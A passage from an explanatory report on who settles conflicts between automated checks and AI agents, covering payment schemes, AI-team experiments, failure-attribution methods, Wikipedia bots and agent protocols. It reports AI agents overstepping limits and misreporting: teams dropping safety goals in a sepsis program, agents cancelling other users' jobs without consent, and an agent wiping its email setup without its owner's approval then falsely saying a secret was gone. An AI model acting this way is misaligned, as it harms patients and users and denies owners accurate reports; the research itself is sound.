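| US customs | Each agency's, within its own area | The goods stay intact | Disagreements between agencies |
| Sanctions checks | Each bank's, on its own part of the payment | The money stays where it stopped | Which bank judged the match correctly |

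The better results of systems with a named arbiter do not show how much the arbiter contributes, because these systems also have other advantages. Card networks can fine their members and move money back after a mistake. British payment firms share one country's law, and the regulator can make them follow the scheme. Each medicine pack has one official record, so an investigator can usually check the pack against it. Organisations may also be more willing to appoint an arbiter where disputes are already easy to settle.

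The operating data don't show whether decisions are correct either. Deadlines and payment rates show only whether a procedure is fast and whether members follow it. A low alert rate could mean that records are accurate or that the check misses counterfeits. The British scheme offers the best evidence of the five because it began on a known date, so Frontier Economics could compare fraud before and after. But nobody has published an independent review of how often sending firms decide claims correctly. Such a review seems worth doing because firms' rejection rates differ widely.

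A private arbiter could not simply overrule Bank B. If Varga were the arms broker, American law would still forbid the payment, and a payment network's ruling would be a poor defence for Bank B if it had released the money. Splitting the cost would also work less well than it does for fraud, because Pryce's loss from a delay is harder to value than a stolen £4,100. The British scheme also excludes international payments.

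The medicine system is a more practical model. Bank A already has Varga's date of birth, as a medicine maker has its own upload records. A rule could require the bank with the fuller file to answer a query within two business hours, the time British banks have to notify each other of a scam. Bank B would still decide whether to release the money, but Pryce would no longer have to relay questions between the banks. A fee for late replies, like the one Visa charges shops, would give Bank A a reason to answer.

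## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Operating records cannot separate the effect of a named arbiter from a network's other advantages. Experiments with AI agents can come closer, because researchers give the same model the same task many times, change only the team's structure, and compare the results. The drawback is that the researchers invent most of the tasks and control every agent.

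### One agent against a team of nine

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams did better on business goals but followed the models' ethical guidelines less closely. Agents given a narrow part of the work tended to drop ethical limits that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

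Four of the same researchers then looked for the cause and a remedy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. (This is Siddarth Srinivasan of Harvard, not the law student who wrote about liability.) The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested each program on 100 others, 28 of which described patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal.

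The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms. A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would miss half the sepsis cases. The conflict here is between goals rather than verdicts on one case, but somebody still has to decide which goal to relax.

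A single agent had to make that choice itself. In the team version, a manager agent split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coder agents. All nine ran on the same model and shared a workspace. The coders could not message each other, and the manager could read the files but not edit them.

Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught sepsis in 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 patients than a single agent did, a drop of 59 percentage points. The drop was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 points for Opus 4.6, or about ten patients each. The difference was small for the other two models, about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

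Each extra treatment cost $3,500 and could save a life. Few hospitals would knowingly refuse to pay that, and on the models with large gaps, single agents with the same two goals mostly chose to pay it. This weakens the defense that the teams made a different choice, not a worse one, because treating fewer patients saves money.

### Remedies that helped and remedies that did not

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. Three kinds of remedy failed to close the gap reliably:

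- **Review.** A coder could not finish a module until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager. In some versions, reviewers also had to consider the safety of the whole program.
- **Shared responsibility.** Every coder was personally responsible for the program's safety and had to fix any problem, whichever module it came from.
- **Escalation.** Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do.

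Other remedies did better. In one, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole program before dividing up the work. In another, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for making sure the finished program met the safety goal and could edit any file. The researchers also tried a group chat and a combination of the safety lead and the written requirements. The table shows the percentage-point change in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

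| Model | Group chat | Document | Safety lead | Lead and document | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 | +59 |
| Opus 4.7 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 | +36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 | +35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 | +1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 | +5 |

The combination was the only remedy that worked reliably on all five models. It might have worked only because it told agents to care about safety, so the researchers also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The combination's scores still fell within the range set by single agents with and without those sentences.

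The safety lead and the manager in the escalation version were both named individuals with the last word on safety, yet only the lead helped much. One likely reason is that the lead had to look at the finished program whether or not anyone complained, while the manager had to act only when a coder reported something. In the ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed in only about 27% of runs that the program was harming patients. If the coders in the escalation version noticed problems about as rarely, the manager usually had nothing to decide.

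The lead could also edit every file, which the manager could not. The experiment changed the duty to look and the power to repair at the same time, so it does not show which mattered more.

### How much diffusion of responsibility explains

Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe the tendency of people in a group to leave to others what they would do if they were alone. Naumov and Tao use the same term in their theorem about elected dictatorships, but they mean that several agents had the power to prevent an outcome. This experiment instead measured whether agents used such power.

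To look for the behaviour, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent did each of three things:

1. Tested the finished program on real data.
2. Discovered that it was harming patients.
3. Tried to fix the problem.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is explained by an intermediate behaviour. Averaged over the five models, a single agent caught a share of sepsis cases 24.1 percentage points higher than a team did. The difference fell to 18.4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, to 16.8 after they added discovery, and to 3.9 after they added attempts to fix the problem. The three behaviours therefore account for 84% of the gap [(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1].

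The same behaviours account for 76% of the improvement from a safety lead but only 6% of that from the safety document. The document seems instead to make coders more cautious within their own modules. That difference would explain why the two remedies work well together.

The 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours, and runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final result when it judged the transcripts, although it had to quote evidence for every finding. The model, the team structure and the three behaviours together explain only 36% of the variation in scores between runs.

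A second task gave weaker results. Agents had to write a program that recommends 50 articles from a set of 90 news articles, 45 of which were false. The goals were to keep false articles to 5% of the list and to reach five million views. Even the 50 most-viewed articles would have had only 4.3 million views, and 72% of them were false. Any full list was at least 10% false, because only 45 articles were true.

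With four models, teams did 12 to 17 points worse than a single agent at keeping false articles out. With Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the sepsis task, teams did only 3 points worse. A team's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another, and tests of a single agent do not predict team behaviour on either task.

Testing, discovery and fixing explained only 16% of the gap on the news task, and that figure was not statistically significant. No ordinary Mythos Preview team discovered the harm, although those teams had the smallest gap. On average, appointing a safety lead alone improved the score by 1.5 points, while the lead and document together recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points that teams lost. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a doubtful explanation for the news results, though it is convincing for the sepsis results. The combined remedy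 helped on both tasks.

The researchers also gave teams ten consulting assignments, from waste management at a car factory to getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the usual chain of command raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller to begin with. An AI model graded the proposals. In one group, 124 of 150 runs had no score, mostly or entirely because the agent had written no proposal, so some comparisons are based on an unrepresentative subset of runs.

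All five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models from other companies may divide work differently, and agents in a team that mixes several models may correct each other more or less often.

### Agents that work for different people

The nine agents in the sepsis team worked for one owner. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user, which is closer to a chain of separate organisations. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. Their models included versions of Claude, GPT and Qwen, though they did not run every model in every test.

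There were four settings, and in each of them the users had to share something scarce. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Setting | What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget too small for everyone's jobs | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
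| Clinic | A full calendar, with details of each urgent case spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |
| Group orders and trips | One shopping cart or booking | Orders that honoured a user's specific request | About twice the team's rate | |

Agents in larger teams often did nothing. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The number of active agents per team also fell, from between two and three to between one and two. The small and large teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause.

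GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that makes itself the arbiter can therefore increase total value, but the users whose jobs it cancels have good reason to object.

Missing information explained fewer of the clinic failures than one might expect. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book an urgent patient in this version, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. The agents often offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Messaging didn't necessarily help either. Across the clinic scenarios that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could use only the shared calendar and patient notes,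 and 69.5% when they could also send messages.

In the group orders, the first agent to check out decided the order for everyone. A user might ask to eat early because of a medication schedule, for example, and that user's agent would pass the request on. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, depending on the model, but had received it in time to use it in only 47% to 67%. Messages could still be waiting for delivery when the agent checked out. Orders met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had received it in time and 19% to 36% when it had not.

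### What a lead has to do

Paliskara and colleagues then tried several ways of putting someone in charge. For the computing budget, they added an extra Claude agent with no jobs of its own. In one version, only this lead could start or stop jobs, and in another it could only advise. Both versions improved results at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

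Formal authority was therefore unnecessary in that setting, probably because the other agents were willing to follow advice. Claude agents rarely interfered with each other's jobs, and the same adviser might have had less success with a team of GPT or Qwen agents.

In the group orders, the researchers let only one agent check out. They reran failed orders under this rule and compared the results with those of a plain rerun and two technical fixes.

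| Change | Requests honoured, Opus 5 | Requests honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| One lead has the sole right to check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Software blocks checkout until the agent reads its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Requiring agents to read each other's messages before acting helped far more than choosing which agent could place the order. The lead had complete authority over the order but could still place it before reading the other agents' messages. Similarly, Bank B's reviewer could release Joan Pryce's payment but did not have Anton Varga's date of birth.

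A precedence rule sometimes made a lead unnecessary. In the software release scenario, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority. Teams whose lead also announced which change to drop reached 97% of the best achievable value. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last item. Some of these tests had only five runs per scenario, so small differences mean little.

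Clearer instructions also worked at the clinic. The strongest set told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives who called separately, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The researchers gave the new instructions only to the teams, so this doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator.

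Together with the sepsis results, these tests support giving somebody a task to do before anything goes wrong, such as testing the whole program, ranking the jobs or reading the messages. An agent that only waits for reports or holds the final approval may change nothing. The successful remedies would be harder to adopt in real chains. One research group ran every agent in these tests, so it could rewrite their instructions or block their purchases, but a clinic cannot do that to a pharmacy's agent.

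### When central checking is worth its cost

An orchestrator can compare agents' results before anyone relies on them, but the comparison takes time and computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations, combining five structures with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave every structure the same budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

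| Structure | How it works | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they reach a consensus | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
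| Hybrid | An orchestrator checks the results, and agents also message each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is for trace-level amplification, which measures the extra computing work that coordination failures create. Kim and colleagues estimate this work from the tokens in the record of each run. The figure does not mean that unchecked teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53.4% of the tasks.

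They also define a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table give 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18, for independent agents and 53.7 / 53.4, or 1.01, for centralised ones. By this measure, teams with central checking fail somewhat less often than teams without it, but no less often than a single agent.

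Team structures that checked results, through an orchestrator or debate, reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent. A team can make fewer factual errors and still fail as many tasks, for instance if it uses too much of its budget on messages.

Structures with checking did better on all three measures than those without, but error amplification, which shows the most dramatic difference, is the least useful for predicting results. When Kim and colleagues accounted for efficiency, overhead and other differences, it had no significant effect of its own on task success. However, each structure has only one amplification value, so they could not easily separate the effect of amplification from that of the structures' other differences.

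Logical contradictions, where an agent asserts two incompatible things or contradicts its own premises, are the errors most similar to conflicting verdicts in a chain. Their rate was 9.1% with an orchestrator and 16.8% with independent agents, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. In the hybrid structure, agents misread messages, clashed over tasks or lost track of the shared state at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone. The second channel of communication apparently gave them more opportunities to make these mistakes.

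Teams did worst on PlanCraft, a planning test in which agents make items in the game Minecraft. A single agent completed 56.8% of these tasks.

| Structure | PlanCraft tasks completed | Loss relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 34.6% | 39% |
| Decentralised | 33.2% | 42% |
| Centralised | 28.2% | 50% |
| Independent | 17.0% | 70% |

To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could see the inventory. Each step depended on the one before, so splitting the work didn't help and used up tokens the agents needed for reasoning.

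Centralised teams did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, completing 63.1% of the tasks against 34.9%. In these tasks, agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately. Averaged across all the tests, teams performed almost exactly as well as a single agent because the large gains and losses offset each other.

An organisation willing to pay for more tokens might lose less performance on sequential tasks than the fixed-budget experiments suggest. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need fewer tokens to coordinate. But a chain of checks is often inherently sequential, so long exchanges between an arbiter and every agent could do more harm than the conflicts they settle.

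### Giving the last agent the final word

Many pipelines have no orchestrator and use whatever the last agent produces. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this rule on multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and school subjects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the question with that proposal in view, and a critic reviewed the result. If the critic chose a different answer, the pipeline used the critic's answer.

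An agent repairs an answer when it changes a wrong one to the right one, and harms an answer when it changes a right one to a wrong one.

| Model acting as critic | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.66% | 0.25% |

Each of these rates matches a whole number of questions from a single test, AGIEval, which draws on standardised exams, although Barrak describes them as totals for all the experiments. Claude's harm rate, for instance, equals 10 out of 526. If the rates come from that test alone, the critics corrected 78 wrong answers and made 19 correct ones wrong in 2,104 reviews.

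Letting the critic have the final say was therefore a good rule overall, since it corrected about four wrong answers for each right answer it made wrong. The case for the rule was much weaker with Claude as the critic, which made five right answers wrong for every eight wrong answers it corrected. A pipeline's owner could not work out this ratio from the critic's behaviour alone, because good and bad changes look alike. Barrak could calculate it only because the questions had known answers.

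When an error survives all three stages, Barrak attributes it to the planner, which made it first. The critic could have chosen any answer, so it would share the blame under a rule based on which agents could have prevented the error. The choice of rule partly explains the finding that most lasting errors begin with the planner. However, the models did differ greatly as planners, with GPT-4o getting 40% of the AGIEval questions wrong in that role and Gemini 7%.

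The models are old, and the write-up calls one of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in the results. The exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful, because any owner with a set of solved cases could use it to measure how often their system's last check overturns a correct verdict.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a team fails, someone has to work out which agent caused the failure and at which step, which researchers call failure attribution. The main benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 records of failed runs. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of them. The other 58 are longer and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. In each record, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

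In the first methods, a language model read the record and named the agent and step at fault. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On records from algorithm-built teams, models that read the whole record at once found the right step less often than they would have by guessing.

The records are hard even for people to interpret. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for somewhere within a five-minute walk. The web-browsing agent made the visible mistake of overlooking the limit, but one could also blame the orchestrator, which noted the limit but didn't enforce it.

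Their method, CHIEF, works through such a record in stages:

1. It divides the run into subtasks and lists what each agent observed, reasoned, did and produced.
2. It links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used.
3. It writes a standard that each subtask should have met, then works backwards through the subtasks that fell short.
4. For each suspect step, it checks whether the input was already wrong, in which case it looks further back.
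5. It discards any error that a later step corrected.

Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with eight alternatives. The scores are for tests in which the method had access to the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step | Algorithm-built teams: agent | Algorithm-built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Reading the whole record at once | 50% | 5% | 61% | 13% |
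| FAMAS, which replays the run repeatedly | 62% | 41% | 56% | 24% |
| GraphTracer, a specially trained model | 75% | 29% | 77% | 50% |
| CHIEF | 78% | 29% | 77% | 52% |

The newer methods are clearly better than the first ones, but the best of them differ only slightly. CHIEF's lead over GraphTracer in naming the right agent on the hand-built team is fewer than two records. When CHIEF was not given the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often lacks, it named the right agent 72% of the time for the hand-built team and 69% for the others.

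FAMAS had the best score for finding the step on the longer records, but it was right only 41% of the time. It replayed each run many times and used about 432,000 tokens per record, roughly eight times as many as CHIEF. Replaying a run also works only if the tools and websites the agents used still respond as they did before. An engineer could use such results to decide where to look first, but they would be weak evidence in a lawsuit between two firms.

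Du and Chen point out that ordinary logs make this worse, because engineers keep them for debugging. The logs don't prove who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. Their system, Audita, needs much stricter records:

- Every agent signs its messages with a digital key.
- Each message cites the earlier messages that it acts on.
- The messages go into a shared record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.
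- Investigators can rerun the agents with one message changed, to check whether the harm would still have happened.

Audita can also identify more than one culprit. It looks for the smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm. In the simplest cases, each sender's degree of responsibility is one divided by the number of messages in that set. If changing one message would have been enough, its sender scores 1. If either of two messages would have caused the harm on its own, both would have to change, and each sender scores 1/2.

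This scoring fills a gap in Naumov and Tao's stricter mathematical definition of responsibility. If two checks run side by side and both wrongly stop a good payment, nobody is responsible under that definition, but here each check scores 1/2. If four checks all pass a bad payment, each scores 1. The scores measure involvement and need not add up to 1. Under Audita, an agent is culpable only if it also broke a duty that applied to it, so a check that followed its rules would be involved in a wrongful stop but not to blame for it.

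In teams of agents solving school maths problems, Audita made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as the standard method. It also identified the responsible parties in simulated robot accidents where Du and Chen had planted the cause. For records of real accidents, it withheld blame, while the AI judges used for comparison always named somebody. Withholding blame is sensible when the record contains too little information, although it leaves an injured person without an answer.

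The system's guarantees hold only if agents influence each other solely through recorded messages and nobody steals a signing key. Exact reruns also require fixed models that always give the same output for the same input. With models that a company runs on its own servers, investigators usually have to repeat the test many times and estimate a probability instead.

A single owner could meet most of these conditions by designing its pipeline around them. The clinic and pharmacy that together gave Nadia Brandt the wrong dose would first have to agree on a shared record and let outsiders rerun their agents. After an injury, at least one of them would probably have a reason to refuse, so they would need to agree before their agents exchanged the first prescription.

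## Observations of bots and AI agents in use

In the experiments, one research group controlled every agent, and nobody was hurt when the agents failed. Automated systems in everyday use belong to many different owners, and their mistakes can waste people's time, destroy their data or deny them a loan. Studying these systems can show whether similar conflicts happen outside the laboratory. But researchers rarely have a comparison group, and they see only the conflicts that left a record or that somebody reported.

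### Counting reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, programs that edit pages without a person approving each change. Most do simple jobs such as repairing links or removing vandalism. Wikipedia keeps a public record of edits, so researchers can count how often one bot has undone another's edits.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) analysed edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. It identified 1,549 bots, linked each one to its human owner, and treated reverts, in which an editor restores an earlier version of an article, as signs of disagreement.

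On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots about 105 times over the period, while the average person reverted other people three times. Bots make far more edits, which explains much of this difference. Reverts of other bots made up 0.2% of bots' edits, while reverts of other people made up 7.9% of human edits.

Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that disputes between bots were more often mutual than disputes between humans. In 46% of the English bot pairs, a bot had answered at least one revert with a revert of its own, compared with 9% of human pairs. Bots typically took about a month to respond, so an exchange could last for years.

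Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate could end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts involved links between language editions of Wikipedia. The researchers believed these conflicts had since stopped, because Wikidata, a central database, began supplying the links in 2013.

### Cleaning up after people

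In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed the idea that a revert shows conflict. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven languages up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles, and examined what the bots had changed.

In one example, the page "Japan-United States relations" redirected readers to the main article. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the main article's title. The redirect now pointed to an outdated title, so a bot called Xqbot corrected it. About seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot corrected the redirect again. This restored the exact text that Xqbot had replaced, so it counted as a revert. Both bots ran the same code and followed the same rule, and any disagreement was between the people who renamed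 the article.

Geiger and Halfaker classified the rest by searching for more than 60 patterns in the notes that bots leave with their edits, then checked random samples by hand.

| Reverts of one bot by another, in articles | Share |
|---|---|
| Repairs to redirects and to links between languages | 95.8% |
| Not answered by a revert from the other bot on the same page | 93.9% |
| Conflicts, on the most cautious estimate | No more than 4% |
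| Conflicts, counting only repeated reverts within 180 days | About 0.5% |

The two studies' figures on mutual reverts are compatible because Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one page at a time. Two bots that each repair thousands of redirects will eventually undo some of each other's edits, even if they never repeatedly revert each other on any one page.

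Geiger and Halfaker's interpretation is more convincing because they looked at the content of the edits. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that supports it, which helped them understand the records but may also have made them sympathetic to its rules. Their method also misses conflicts that don't produce a revert, such as when one bot adds a statement that contradicts another's.

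Companies could easily make the same counting mistake. If Bank A clears a payment and then stops it after a regulator updates a list, the two verdicts differ, but nothing has gone wrong.

### Who ended the real fights

Before a bot can edit articles on the English Wikipedia, its owner must get permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that includes bot developers and other editors. The owner proposes a specific task, and any editor can object. After approval, the owner must respond to complaints or risk losing permission. Any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions, and the most difficult disputes can go to the Arbitration Committee.

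Geiger and Halfaker describe several conflicts that were genuine:

| Bots | Cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them | A developer fixed it in 2012, over two years after it began |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, and AnomieBOT put them back | CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug, after 396 reverts |
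| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator changed the instructions for one bot but not the other | RussBot's developer noticed and corrected the instructions |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | The developers disagreed about which links a list of mathematical topics should contain | Editors reached a compromise after two months |

Only the last of these cases required anyone to choose between owners who wanted different things. After a 17,500-word debate, the editors decided that Mathbot would follow the general rules in its public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics volunteers. The other three cases needed only an owner willing to fix the problem once someone noticed it.

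Approval did not prevent these conflicts. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II both had permission for their tasks, and no committee could have foreseen the bug. The approval system probably helped mainly by giving each bot an owner who had to answer complaints. Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that Wikipedia's editors hadn't already noticed and resolved.

Nobody can measure how much Wikipedia's approvals group reduces conflict, because there is no similar encyclopedia without one to compare it with. Wikipedia also has advantages that most chains lack. All the bots work on one platform with a public record, and an editor can undo almost any mistake, which a pharmacy can't do once a patient has taken a dose.

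### Agents that took instructions from several people

Bots on Wikipedia follow their owners' code, but an AI agent may also take instructions from anyone who can send it a message. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents, each with an owner, memory, file storage, chat and the ability to run commands, and had them open email accounts. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, many deliberately looking for failures.

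In one case, someone other than the owner emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its entire local email setup, with the requester's approval but without asking its owner. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the email software.

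Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame:

- the person who made the request
- the agent
- the owner, who had not set access controls
- the developers of the agent software, which allowed unrestricted commands
- the company that trained the model

They leave the question open. The agent cannot bear consequences, so one or more of the others must be accountable. Several of them could have prevented the loss. For example, the requester could have dropped the request, and the owner could have limited what Ash could delete. In Naumov and Tao's terms, this looks more like diffusion of responsibility than a responsibility gap.

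The agents had no reliable rule for choosing between conflicting instructions. Their configuration named an owner, but they tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully. An agent needs a dependable way to check who is writing, as well as a rule that its owner comes first, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text.

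Two other agents, Doug and Mira, received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they accepted a reply from one of the disputed accounts as proof. Their agreement added little assurance because both relied on the same faulty check.

In a separate incident, a researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, both posted summaries of their work in a shared chat channel, where Doug saw the difference and warned Mira. Mira asked their owner whether it should be more like Doug, and the two agents agreed to be more cautious.

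That conflict came to light because both agents reported to the same place, and their single owner could settle it. The agents at Nadia Brandt's clinic and pharmacy disagreed about the dose of her blood thinner, but they had no shared channel that could reveal the conflict and no common owner who could resolve it.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. The agent software was at an early stage and had bugs, and the agents had wider permissions than a cautious company would allow. The cases are still a useful list of situations that an owner should plan for.

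### Amazon's advice to builders

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells services for running teams of agents and publishes guidance for the people who build them. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* recommends a dedicated arbiter agent that acts only when another agent asks for a ruling. It suggests a different kind of rule for each of three problems:

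| Problem | How the arbiter settles it |
|---|---|
| Two agents need the same resource | A fixed order of priority |
| Two agents reach conflicting decisions | A comparison of confidence scores |
| An action breaks a constraint | Instructions for undoing the action |

If the arbiter cannot resolve a conflict, it passes the case to a person. Builders should store the rules separately so that they can correct a bad one quickly, and track how often conflicts occur, how long rulings take and which pairs of agents conflict most. AWS warns against sending every interaction through the arbiter because that would slow the system down. This fits the experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which the overhead of coordination often outweighed its benefits.

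The arbiter's main weakness is that it waits for a request, much as the manager in the sepsis experiment waited for reports. The pharmacy's agent treated Brandt's new dose as a typing error, so it would have had no reason to request a ruling. Where a mistake could injure someone, it would be safer for the arbiter to compare the agents' outputs without being asked.

Confidence scores can also mislead. Bank B's software might be very confident in its match for Anton Varga and still have the wrong man.

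AWS presents the design as good practice but gives no test results. The design also assumes that one organisation can set the rules for every agent.

### What the protocols leave out

Agents from different companies need common protocols to exchange messages. Two of the main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to connect agents with tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed so that agents can find each other and delegate tasks.

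Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined the specifications of these two protocols and three others. None had a procedure for voting, for recording a minority view or for sending a disputed decision to a person. The closest features were much more limited:

| Protocol | Main purpose | Closest feature to settling a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | A tool can ask the user for information |
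| A2A | Delegating tasks | An agent can pass a task to another agent that has a person behind it |
| ACP | Structured messages | Two agents can propose, accept, reject or counter |
| ANP | Routing messages | None |
| ERC-8004 | Recording identity and reputation | Validators can each record their own judgement |

A2A has no task state for two agents whose results are incompatible. The states in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* include completed, failed, cancelled, rejected and waiting for input, and the Agentic AI Foundation also lists one for tasks that need authentication. If the clinic's and pharmacy's agents used A2A, both could correctly report their tasks as completed while Brandt received the wrong dose. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes using A2A messages to resolve conflicts, but acknowledges that the specification does not define how.

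Kang and Diponegoro examined the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A revision announced in July 2026 removed sessions, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Software that needs to connect several requests must issue its own reference and have the agent send it back. A company that wants to detect two contradictory instructions about one prescription would therefore have to link the requests itself.

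Even a correctly delivered message can cause a conflict if two agents interpret it differently. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compared 18 protocols and found that most were fairly mature at carrying messages, but several had much weaker support for establishing a shared meaning.

These omissions are not necessarily design faults. Card networks settle disputes through rules that bind their members, and agents could use similar rules on top of a simple messaging protocol. Kang and Diponegoro also favour a separate layer for such decisions. A2A already allows extensions, but when Kang and Diponegoro wrote in June, none of the four official ones covered governance. They thought the gap could narrow considerably within six to twelve months.

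The checklist also suits a committee of agents better than a chain. Voting might help five agents judge a proposed design, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a payment breaks sanctions law. A precedence rule would often be more useful, but the checklist has no separate category for one.

### Naming an owner

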